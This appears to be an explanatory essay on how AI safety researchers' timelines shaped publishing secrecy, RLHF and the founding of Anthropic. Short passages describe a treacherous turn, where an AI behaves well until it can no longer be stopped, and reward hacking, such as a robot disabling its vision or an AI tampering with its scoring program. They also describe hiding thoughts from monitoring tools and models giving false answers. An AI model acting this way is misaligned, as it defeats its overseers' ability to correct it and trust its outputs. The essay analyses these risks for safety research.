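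Sutskever's email is the clearest connection between timelines and publishing at OpenAI, though he was worried about who would build AI, while MIRI worried about how much time remained. He also tied openness to how close OpenAI was to succeeding and gave no date, so his view did not depend on a change in his forecast. OpenAI published the email with others in 2024, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, whose lawsuit accused the company of becoming a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that the emails showed Musk agreeing at the time that OpenAI would not always share its science. OpenAI had an interest in publishing them, but Sutskever wrote his long before the lawsuit. Commercial advantage can also explain why a company that sells AI shares less of its research, whatever it believes about AGI.

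The 2018 charter made this expectation official policy. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It described the timeline to AGI as uncertain and set no date or level of capability at which publishing should decline. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. For this promise it did give a time frame, suggesting that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

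OpenAI quoted the publishing clause ten months later in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. On subjects that were common in that text, it produced reasonable passages about half the time. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

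None of those dangers depends on when AGI will arrive, and OpenAI gave no AGI forecast as a reason. What it published also counts against a timeline explanation. OpenAI withheld a finished tool that people could misuse, but it explained that GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data, and suggested that more computing power and data would improve performance further. Someone who wanted to delay AGI would have kept quiet about the method and how well it responded to scale.

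OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with models of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The intervals were meant to give people time to study each version and prepare for the next. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI thought a detector of machine-written text would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s.

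By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, nine months after announcing it (*Release Strategies and Language Models*).

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which collected responses from the time, reports that the press and Twitter mostly treated OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open version of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it. Cohen's objection has some force because replication was clearly possible, though only for a few skilled groups, whereas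 anyone could have downloaded a public release. The staged release couldn't show how secrecy affects AGI timelines, since OpenAI had already published the ideas.

### Keeping the forecasts themselves private

Some people may also have kept quiet about how soon they expected AGI. The evidence is one person's memory, posted as a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post in which Yudkowsky asked whether he had been unfair to Open Philanthropy. The commenter recalled attending a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts said they wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The commenter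 believed that this confidentiality considerably affected how Open Philanthropy's beliefs appeared at the time.

The commenter did not name the speakers or give details, because the event was confidential. Two other recollections in the same discussion make it plausible that people privately held short timelines, but neither confirms why the 2018 speakers wanted secrecy. MacAskill remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for timelines of about five years. He also recalled that many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Ord reported that he ran a private exercise with FHI staff in 2017, in which the eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079 and the middle of them was 2034.

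If the recollection is accurate, the speakers treated a forecast much as MIRI treated a research result. Announcing that AGI was close could bring it closer by attracting competitors. The drawback of secrecy is that others in the field can see that their colleagues are alarmed but can't examine the reasons, so they have to take the alarm on trust or ignore it. The commenter wished that people who couldn't publish their beliefs would at least publish hashes of them. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and publishing one lets the writer prove later what the text said without revealing it now.

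### The price of secrecy

MIRI predicted most of the objections to its policy. Soares expected it to become harder to recruit and assess researchers, help safety researchers elsewhere, get comments from outside scientists, and raise money from donors who could not see the work. He expected these drawbacks, and the effort of keeping things private, to be substantial. Outside readers also worried that students, who had prepared for this kind of research by reading MIRI's papers, might now spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

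To recruit people while publishing less, MIRI met them directly through workshops, internships and a summer programme for mathematicians. Soares was not very worried about depriving other researchers of early results, because people who had read MIRI's published papers often misunderstood what the work was for. That is a fair point about casual readers, but it doesn't apply well to the few outsiders working on the same problems. Soares acknowledged that losing collaboration with them was "a real cost and not worth dismissing".

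There is little sign of the expected damage to fundraising. Open Philanthropy's support more than tripled between 2017 and 2020, even though MIRI made most of its research private during that time. The loss of feedback looks more serious. Soares himself could not tell why the new programme had failed, and outside specialists who might have helped had little to examine. Secrecy also limited what others could learn from the failure. Publishing a failed method can save another group several years, and is much less likely to hasten AGI than publishing a successful one.

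Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision to publish less would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. The data turned out to be limited, because outsiders can't compare the research MIRI did in private with what it would have done in public.

MIRI's confidential period lasted about four or five years. By the end of it, MIRI had scaled back the programme that confidentiality mainly protected, and it went on to make policy and communications its priority. In 2018 it had justified secrecy partly by saying that outreach was not what it did best, but that reason no longer applied once its main work was persuading the public and governments. MIRI still expected AGI soon when it made this change, but it had become less confident that its own technical research could solve the alignment problem in time.

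## Why did safety researchers turn to the models that already existed?

While MIRI privately looked for an alternative to deep learning, other safety researchers began to study deep learning. Few of them gave short timelines as their main reason, and some gave no forecast at all. Short timelines do support this choice, though, because AI that arrives soon will probably come from existing methods.

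### Prosaic AI

Paul Christiano made the argument most directly in a November 2016 essay, shortly before he joined OpenAI full-time. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic AI alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what people want.

Christiano expected prosaic AGI to learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Profit is easy to express as a number, but nobody knew how to do the same for human wishes. He imagined a company made entirely of software and trained to maximise profit. Its shareholders might do well as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but as AI improved, such companies would become much more powerful than their owners or the police.

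He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. If it was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He also guessed that, given diminishing returns, an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI came within 15 years.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how these beliefs support each other. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and present methods would produce it in 80% of those cases but in only 30% of the later ones. The overall chance that AGI is prosaic is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%. Now give work on the early cases ten times the weight, as Christiano did. The early cases then have a weight of 0.2 × 10, or 2, and the later ones 0.8, so prosaic AGI accounts for (2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) ÷ 2.8, or about 66% of the value of alignment work. A researcher who thinks prosaic AGI is less likely than not can still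 have good reason to make it their main focus.

Christiano also responded to the worry that it was too early to start. He argued that even if the right approach to alignment depended entirely on some unknown detail of how AGI will work, a researcher could work on the most likely possibility. If that possibility had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most four times as productive. He thought only a few large design decisions could matter this much.

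His essay argued mainly for focusing alignment research on present methods, and only partly for running experiments. He thought that having AGI to work on might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not lead them to understand the problem if they had no idea how to proceed. Alignment proposals were then so undeveloped that researchers needed better ideas before they could know which experiments to run.

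### Would the lessons carry over?

The main objection to studying existing models is that the most dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are far more capable. Researchers call the worst version a treacherous turn. An AI that understands it is in training and wants something its developers would not approve of has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. A weak system can't make such a plan, so tests on weak systems may give reassuring results that do not hold for strong ones. With this in mind, MIRI wrote in its 2016 agenda on machine learning that a solution was unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some fact it could discover.

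MIRI's leading researchers went further and doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. He added that good evidence that the problem was infeasible would be valuable, because researchers would know that they could not catch up on alignment after building AGI, and AI developers might take the need for coordination more seriously.

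In early 2017 MIRI publicised an explanation of why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone could align a system built with present methods. When AGI would arrive was a smaller part of the difference, since MIRI also came to expect it sooner that year.

### Problems without a date

Five months before his essay, Christiano had been one of six authors of a paper that recommended work on current systems without making any forecast. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five causes of accidents in machine learning and called them "ready for experimentation today". They illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices:

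- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
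- Distributional shift: the robot applies habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

These problems are harder than they sound. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for every change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything too. The designer could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had stood still, although standing still may cause an accident if the robot is carrying something heavy. The designer could also penalise the robot for having influence, using a standard measure of how much information its actions carry about the future. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

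Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on each problem. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and testing whether it could tell when it was likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. They justified the research by trends in AI, including the growth of reinforcement learning, more complex environments and more autonomous systems. They gave no date for AGI in their introduction or conclusion. They thought discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation, and expected practical research to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

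Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could accept all of this. At least one of the authors, Christiano, did have a view on timelines, which he published within months. But they were writing for machine learning researchers, many of whom distrusted talk of superintelligence, so they had an obvious reason to leave forecasts out. Still, they showed that a researcher could turn to existing models for reasons unrelated to timelines.

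### Training on human preferences

The best-known product of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to act in ways they rated highly. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought this was impractical because human judgments are expensive.

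RLHF reduces the expense by training a second model to imitate the judges. People first compare pairs of outputs, such as two summaries of the same article, and choose the better one. Researchers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each output a score r, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

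If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. In the last step, the main model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards higher scores. A limited number of human comparisons can thus guide far more training than people could supervise directly.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so the main model can learn to exploit its mistakes. When OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts in 2020, pushing too hard for high scores produced strange, repetitive and sometimes offensive summaries. They therefore penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which it had learned from human-written examples. With the penalty in place, the model wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own.

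Applying RLHF to language models took longer than Christiano had planned. For the first RLHF project at OpenAI, in 2017, he had considered simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The project was surprisingly successful. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018, but an early prototype built on an older kind of neural network did not look promising enough to expand. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first language-model project in 2019. Others at OpenAI later applied the method to products, and by 2023 it was a key part of training leading models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

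Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He wanted to develop methods that might still work when people could no longer judge an AI's output unaided, such as having AI systems help the judges or having two systems debate in front of them. These methods all need a way to learn from expensive judgments, so he wanted to show that such learning was practical.

### Safer AI, or just sooner?

RLHF also made language models easier to sell. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, defended Christiano's decision to work on RLHF. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions. It is hard to convince people that RLHF will fail in some subtle way if nobody has used it, and researchers can observe a working system's failures instead of guessing at them.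 The work also gave safety researchers experience in turning theories into practice, which he thought many of them lacked.

He then considered the case against RLHF. It might bring dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable, and it might hide problems by training models to avoid only behaviour that looks bad. Some researchers also thought it was less safe than training a model to imitate human examples, while others thought the approach could never work and distracted people from that fact.

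Christiano answered the first charge by arguing that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, since imitation worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He also thought that deliberately leaving AI less useful would only delay investment and make later progress more abrupt. He made a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

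A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed sharply. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment and owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano instead credited the chat format, the free and easy access, and the public's failure to notice how good language models had already become. He first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but came close to accepting it once the commenter explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

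They also argued about how much RLHF improved the models. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on outputs that human reviewers rated highly and a later version with RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the two versions might also have been trained on different data. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in early 2023, the first commenter took it as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot without RLHF. He was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly.

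Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they accelerated AI. Christiano replied that getting a result earlier has value even if others would have reached it later, and that both its benefits and its harms have to be measured. That is right, but the same reasoning applies to RLHF's commercial effect, which he had played down by saying that others would have done the same work.

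He was more persuaded by the criticism that safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, because the research that was supposed to follow it mostly did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with stronger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong about the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred. He had been too optimistic about when models would be good enough for the next experiment, which is also a kind of timeline. By early 2023 the commercial benefits of RLHF were clear, but most of the safety benefits still depended on future research.

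### Practising on GPT-3

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who had completed Open Philanthropy's forecast of transformative AI the year before, proposed a research programme that built on RLHF. Its goal was to align "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that could outperform at least some people at a particular task. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on a great deal of medical writing and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text, so it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people can get a model to use knowledge they lack, and how they can check that it has done so.

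Her main suggestion was a test called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. Researchers could first train a model to write short programs with feedback from expert software engineers. They would then try to match those results using only people who can't program, perhaps by splitting the task into small parts or having other models explain the code. Comparing the two versions would show how close the non-experts had come. If the same techniques worked in several fields, they might still work when a model surpassed every expert and no such comparison was possible.

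Cotra had spent much of the previous period forecasting AI, but she mentioned timelines only in passing in her case for this work. She expected engineers to eventually work out many practical details, such as how to choose and train human judges, and wrote that speeding this up would be especially valuable if timelines were short. Her main reason for the work was that people should practise what they will later need to do well. She also expected it to help the field find serious problems sooner, while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

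She was unsure how much this would help against a treacherous turn, but she thought smaller deceptions would probably appear first, and that researchers who understood neural networks well could look for situations that provoke them. A thought experiment in the later RLHF discussion makes this less reassuring. A researcher sees an AI tamper with the program that scores it and adds a penalty for getting close to doing so, which stops the tampering. But a more capable AI might learn many harmless facts about its environment without approaching the scoring program, and later combine them into a plan that the penalty was never designed to catch. Stopping the simple tampering would then be little evidence that researchers could prevent the more sophisticated kind.

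Yudkowsky commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal and was more positive than she had expected, though he would have set different priorities. He wanted researchers to find out what GPT-3 was "thinking" and to locate its medical knowledge inside the network, whereas Cotra's examples mostly relied on better feedback from outside it. He also warned that a sufficiently capable AI could hide its thoughts from such tools, and that companies in a race might ignore any warning signs the tools revealed before then.

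Cotra also considered whether impressive demonstrations would attract money to AI. She estimated that the world spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on this kind of alignment research, so each dollar of research would have to attract about $100 of AI investment to increase both by the same proportion. She doubted that it would. If the commenter on RLHF was right about the $10 billion, and even half of it was due to RLHF, the research attracted more than $100 per dollar unless it cost at least $50 million.

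### Shorter timelines or better models?

Much of this shift would probably have happened even if beliefs about AI timelines had not changed. Cotra noted that until about 2019 researchers had almost no access to models that could outperform people at tasks without a clear measure of success, and that most alignment agendas were older than that. Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language models in 2017 but had to wait for better models and training infrastructure, which were available by 2019. His forecast may have led him to choose the problem, but it did not determine when he could work on it.

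Experiments also suited a growing field. Cotra thought a capable software engineer could retrain and start contributing within 6 to 12 months, whereas theoretical research depended on judgment that is hard to teach. Funders and reviewers could assess experiments more easily than theoretical work, and a good result might impress machine learning researchers who had no interest in AGI. These advantages would appeal to people whether they expected AGI in 2030 or 2070.

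MIRI came to expect AGI sooner and then cut back its work on existing methods, so a shorter timeline was not enough to turn researchers towards current models. Amodei and colleagues showed that researchers could make the case for such work without citing a short timeline. But convenience can't explain Christiano's essay, which he wrote when there was little to experiment on and his own proposals could not yet be turned into code. He explicitly gave the chance of early AGI as a reason to study present methods. Timelines help to explain why a few influential people chose this direction early, but better models explain more of why so many others followed.

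By the middle of the 2020s, work on existing systems dominated the field. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy make up 6% of recent events, which gives no sign that theory has revived. But event counts are a poor measure of how many researchers work on theory, and the category also includes strategy. The field has also grown so much that 6% of its full-time workers in 2025 would still be about 66 people. Christiano himself left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. According to Cotra, he thought theory was the better use of his own time, but considered experiments on existing models among the best kinds of alignment research for large numbers of people to do.

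## How did belief in scaling lead to the founding of Anthropic?

Around the time Christiano left OpenAI to return to theory, a larger group of his colleagues left to train bigger models. They founded Anthropic, which builds large language models and studies how to make them safe, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3, and they believed that these models would keep improving as developers used more compute. This belief explains why they started a company to train models and why they hurried. It doesn't explain as well why they left OpenAI, because OpenAI's leaders largely shared it.

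### The scaling laws

The scaling hypothesis is the view that making neural networks larger, with more data and compute, is enough or nearly enough to reach general intelligence. Its best evidence came from scaling laws, which are much narrower. Researchers fit these formulas to experimental results to relate a model's size, data and compute to how well it predicts text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI worked out the best-known scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical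 probability of about 5%.

When compute was the only limit, and the researchers divided it well between a larger model and more training, the loss followed

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050,

where C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

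These returns are poor, but the formula held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of results departing from the trend at the top of the range. Network design hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Later work suggests that the exponent shrinks as models grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists an exponent of 0.048 for GPT-3, almost the same as Kaplan's, but its own experiments fit better with two exponents, about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. On a simple power law, these exponents would have very different consequences:

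| Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 23% | about 400 times |
| 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |
| 0.032 | 7% | about 2.6 billion times |

A simple power law also leaves out the floor on the loss, the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), ignoring this floor can easily lead researchers to underestimate the exponent by a factor of more than two. Small improvements also look more important when measured against only the avoidable loss. Kaplan and colleagues guessed very roughly that the floor might be 1.7. If so, a drop in loss from 3.0 to 2.67 would be an 11% cut in total loss but a 25% cut in avoidable loss.

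*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of particular experiments, because the slopes depend on how models are trained. Kaplan and colleagues had found a limit in their own equations. They used most additional compute for larger models and little for more data, so a shortage of data would eventually slow progress. They expected this to happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.) They described this as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days a few months later.

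### Why a smooth curve made AGI look closer

Nobody can say when new ideas will come, but if AGI depends mostly on compute, forecasters can at least try to project its date from how fast chips will improve and how much people will spend on them. In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", Kaplan and colleagues thanked Ajeya Cotra, who was then building Open Philanthropy's compute-based forecast, for discussing the work or commenting on drafts.

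GPT-3 was the first large test of the scaling law. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. If the compute also grew about a hundredfold, the law predicted that the loss would fall by only 21%. But GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 did poorly.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, explained why he found the evidence for scaling persuasive. He had expected performance to fall below the trend at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still on it. GPT-3 was also cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, which could afford models 100 to 1,000 times more expensive. If the trend continued, they could already buy much of the progress that people had expected to wait for. Many researchers had assumed that abilities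 like GPT-3's would need more complicated designs, and Gwern concluded that those researchers had no working model of how AI progresses.

The argument is stronger against people who expected scaling to fail than as a forecast of AGI. The curve tracks loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They compared the trend to economic growth, which can look smooth overall without showing which technologies produce it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Amodei gave the example of a model with 5 billion parameters that always got sums with two- or three-digit numbers wrong, while one with 100 billion got 70 or 80% of them right, although the loss had fallen smoothly in between.

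Abilities can therefore appear sooner than the loss curve seems to suggest, but the curve doesn't show when a particular ability will appear or which point corresponds to AGI. Amodei called scaling "a big part of the path to AGI", which allows for other requirements. Years later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he extrapolated a different trend, in which models had gone from high-school to undergraduate level and were starting to reach PhD level, about one step a year. That trend is closer to what people want to know, but such levels are much harder to measure than loss.

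Sceptics of scaling had a reasonable case at the time. The GPT-3-era essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Later models have contradicted that prediction, but developers also changed how they trained them, so their success does not prove that size alone was enough.

### From GPT-2 to Anthropic

In 2014, Amodei joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where his team found that speech recognition improved steadily with larger models. He recalled in a July 2025 profile by the technology newsletter Big Technology that these "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. He joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety and, according to his website, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

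Amodei led both the safety work and the scaling, and he saw them as parts of one plan. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, he argued after GPT-2 that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but delay its release. He reasoned that this would give OpenAI time to work on safety before rivals had a comparable model. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually because they thought it would be more predictable. OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project 50–60% of its compute.

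The plan depended on decisions that Amodei did not control, such as when OpenAI released models, how it sold them and how it represented itself to the public. OpenAI launched a paid service based on GPT-3 soon after announcing the model. Jack Clark, the policy director, told Big Technology that he and his allies were spending half their time trying to convince colleagues of their views.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020. Daniela Amodei later said that seven people moved together. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, June 2021) put the number at eleven, probably because it included early staff as well as founders. At least four of the ten people who wrote the scaling laws paper were founders: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei.

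In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long supported work on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. Anthropic (2021) said the money would pay for "computationally-intensive research" into large systems that people could steer and understand. It raised a further $580 million in 2022, which it said would help it study the safety of models that use a great deal of compute. Both sums were far larger than the roughly $3 million that the AI safety field had spent in 2015.

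### Belief in scaling, or distrust of OpenAI?

In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that models would keep improving as compute increased, with "almost no end to this". The other was that scale alone would not make models safe, because adding compute does not set a model's values. The group's members trusted each other and wanted to work together, so they started a company.

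Amodei gave a similar account in the 2022 podcast. He described a bet on "scaling plus safety" that his group had been making inside a larger organisation, and said they eventually wanted an organisation devoted entirely to it. He said this more than a year after the group left, but the scaling paper and GPT-3 show that they were already working on scaling before then. Amodei's part in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and in the early work on human feedback shows the same for safety.

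Statements from the time of the split mention neither belief as a reason for leaving. When OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on 29 December, it said that Amodei and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. It also stressed their common goals and said it looked forward to working together. Five months later, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), in the *Financial Times*, reported that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

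Amodei was blunter in 2025, when he told Big Technology that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that people who work for someone who isn't are "just contributing to something bad". Some at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as an attempt to take control of the company. Both sides had an interest in the accounts they gave. OpenAI wanted the departure to look friendly, Anthropic was recruiting researchers in 2022, and by 2025 the two companies were direct competitors. But the *Financial Times* had reported a disagreement over direction within months of the departure, so Amodei did not invent the leadership dispute later.

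Conflict over products and leadership explains why the founders left OpenAI better than their belief in scaling does. That belief could not have caused the split by itself, since OpenAI's leaders had given Amodei more than half of their compute to test it. It does explain why the founders started a company rather than going to a university or a non-profit as many others did. They thought the most important systems would be the largest ones, so they needed a great deal of money and computing power, and a company was the easiest way to get both.

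The belief also made them hurry. Hao quotes one of the people who left as saying that anyone who wanted to start a rival was "on a clock", because scaling laws meant the cost of training leading models would keep rising. This was a deadline for entering the field, not a forecast of AGI, and none of the accounts from 2020 to 2022 gives a date for AGI as a reason. The founders could have felt the same pressure if they had expected AGI in 2050, as long as they expected training costs to keep rising.

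### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10 or 20% risk that AI would go badly wrong. Anthropic's founders still chose to build it because they thought other companies would develop powerful AI whether or not they took part, so it was better for careful people to be among the leaders. Clark recalled in 2025 that much of this had felt "inevitable" from the inside, because they had worked on the scaling laws and could see that the models would get good.

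Critics in the safety community reply that the founders did much to bring it about. They published the scaling laws and described how they had trained GPT-3, which showed every competitor that a simple method worked and how much compute it took. OpenAI had warned about the dangers of GPT-2, but its researchers then built GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Later events support part of this charge. In 2020 Gwern thought that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Two years later, Gwern wrote that several organisations had built their own versions and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but that the leaders of Google and Meta held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. GPT-3 seems to have convinced researchers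 before it affected the largest companies' budgets.

It is much harder to say how much time was lost. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and chips were getting cheaper, so another company would probably have built something similar eventually. Critics guess that the founders' work brought it forward by years. Christiano estimated the effects of human feedback and ChatGPT in days and weeks, but he was estimating how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, while the critics mean the arrival of a product like ChatGPT. Neither side can observe what would have happened without OpenAI.

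Some people at OpenAI also argued for scaling early to avoid a sudden jump later. If developers hold back while chips improve, somebody can eventually train a vastly larger model in one step, before safety researchers have had any practice on the models in between. Christiano called this a common motivation in OpenAI's early days and thought in hindsight that the effect was real. Critics answer that buying chips also encourages manufacturers to make more, so using up the existing supply may not reduce the later jump by much. A safety group that expects a race could also do less to encourage one by keeping its results private, as MIRI did.

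The inevitability argument is stronger for the founding of Anthropic than for the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, because the method was public by 2021. Anthropic also tried at first not to push the race forward. It said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude could have reached the public before ChatGPT did. Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023, once the gap between it and publicly available models was smaller.

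### Does safety research need the strongest models?

Daniela Amodei argued in 2022 that models of different sizes have different safety problems. A small model may give incoherent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Some larger models consistently give a false answer, which the person asking discovers only by rephrasing the question. She described this as something like lying, though she did not think the models had intentions. Researchers who had only small models would never have seen the problem. Her brother added that studying how abilities suddenly appear in today's models might prepare researchers for fast changes in more powerful ones. He was less interested in debating how an AI might one day threaten humanity, because he found the argument plausible but hard to work on.

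This argument adds to the case for experiments on existing models the claim that researchers need to work on the largest ones. It is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the strongest models, but it doesn't show that they have to build them. They could work inside an existing laboratory, or study its models under an agreement. Amodei found at OpenAI that the people who train models do not necessarily decide what happens to them, and an outside researcher would have even less say. That makes access less useful, but it is an argument about control more than about research.

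The founders saw building models as a kind of infrastructure. Dario Amodei compared a large model to a computing cluster, which is neutral until someone decides how to use it. His sister described capabilities work as the company's "central pillar" and safety research as a "helix" that wraps around every project. Critics say capabilities work is not neutral, since a stronger model is useful to customers and alarms competitors before anyone has done safety research on it.

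Anthropic's need for money made this problem worse, because a company that has to be ahead to pay for its research can't also stay slightly behind to avoid speeding up the race. The company told investors that it could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, and then decided to sell them mainly to businesses. Amodei said that serving businesses gave "a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible", because a drug company will pay for the difference between undergraduate and graduate biochemistry while most chatbot users won't notice it. Business customers can also switch suppliers easily. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and buys from Anthropic, told Big Technology that there was a clear advantage in being six months or a year ahead of everyone else.

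### Can a leading company change its rivals?

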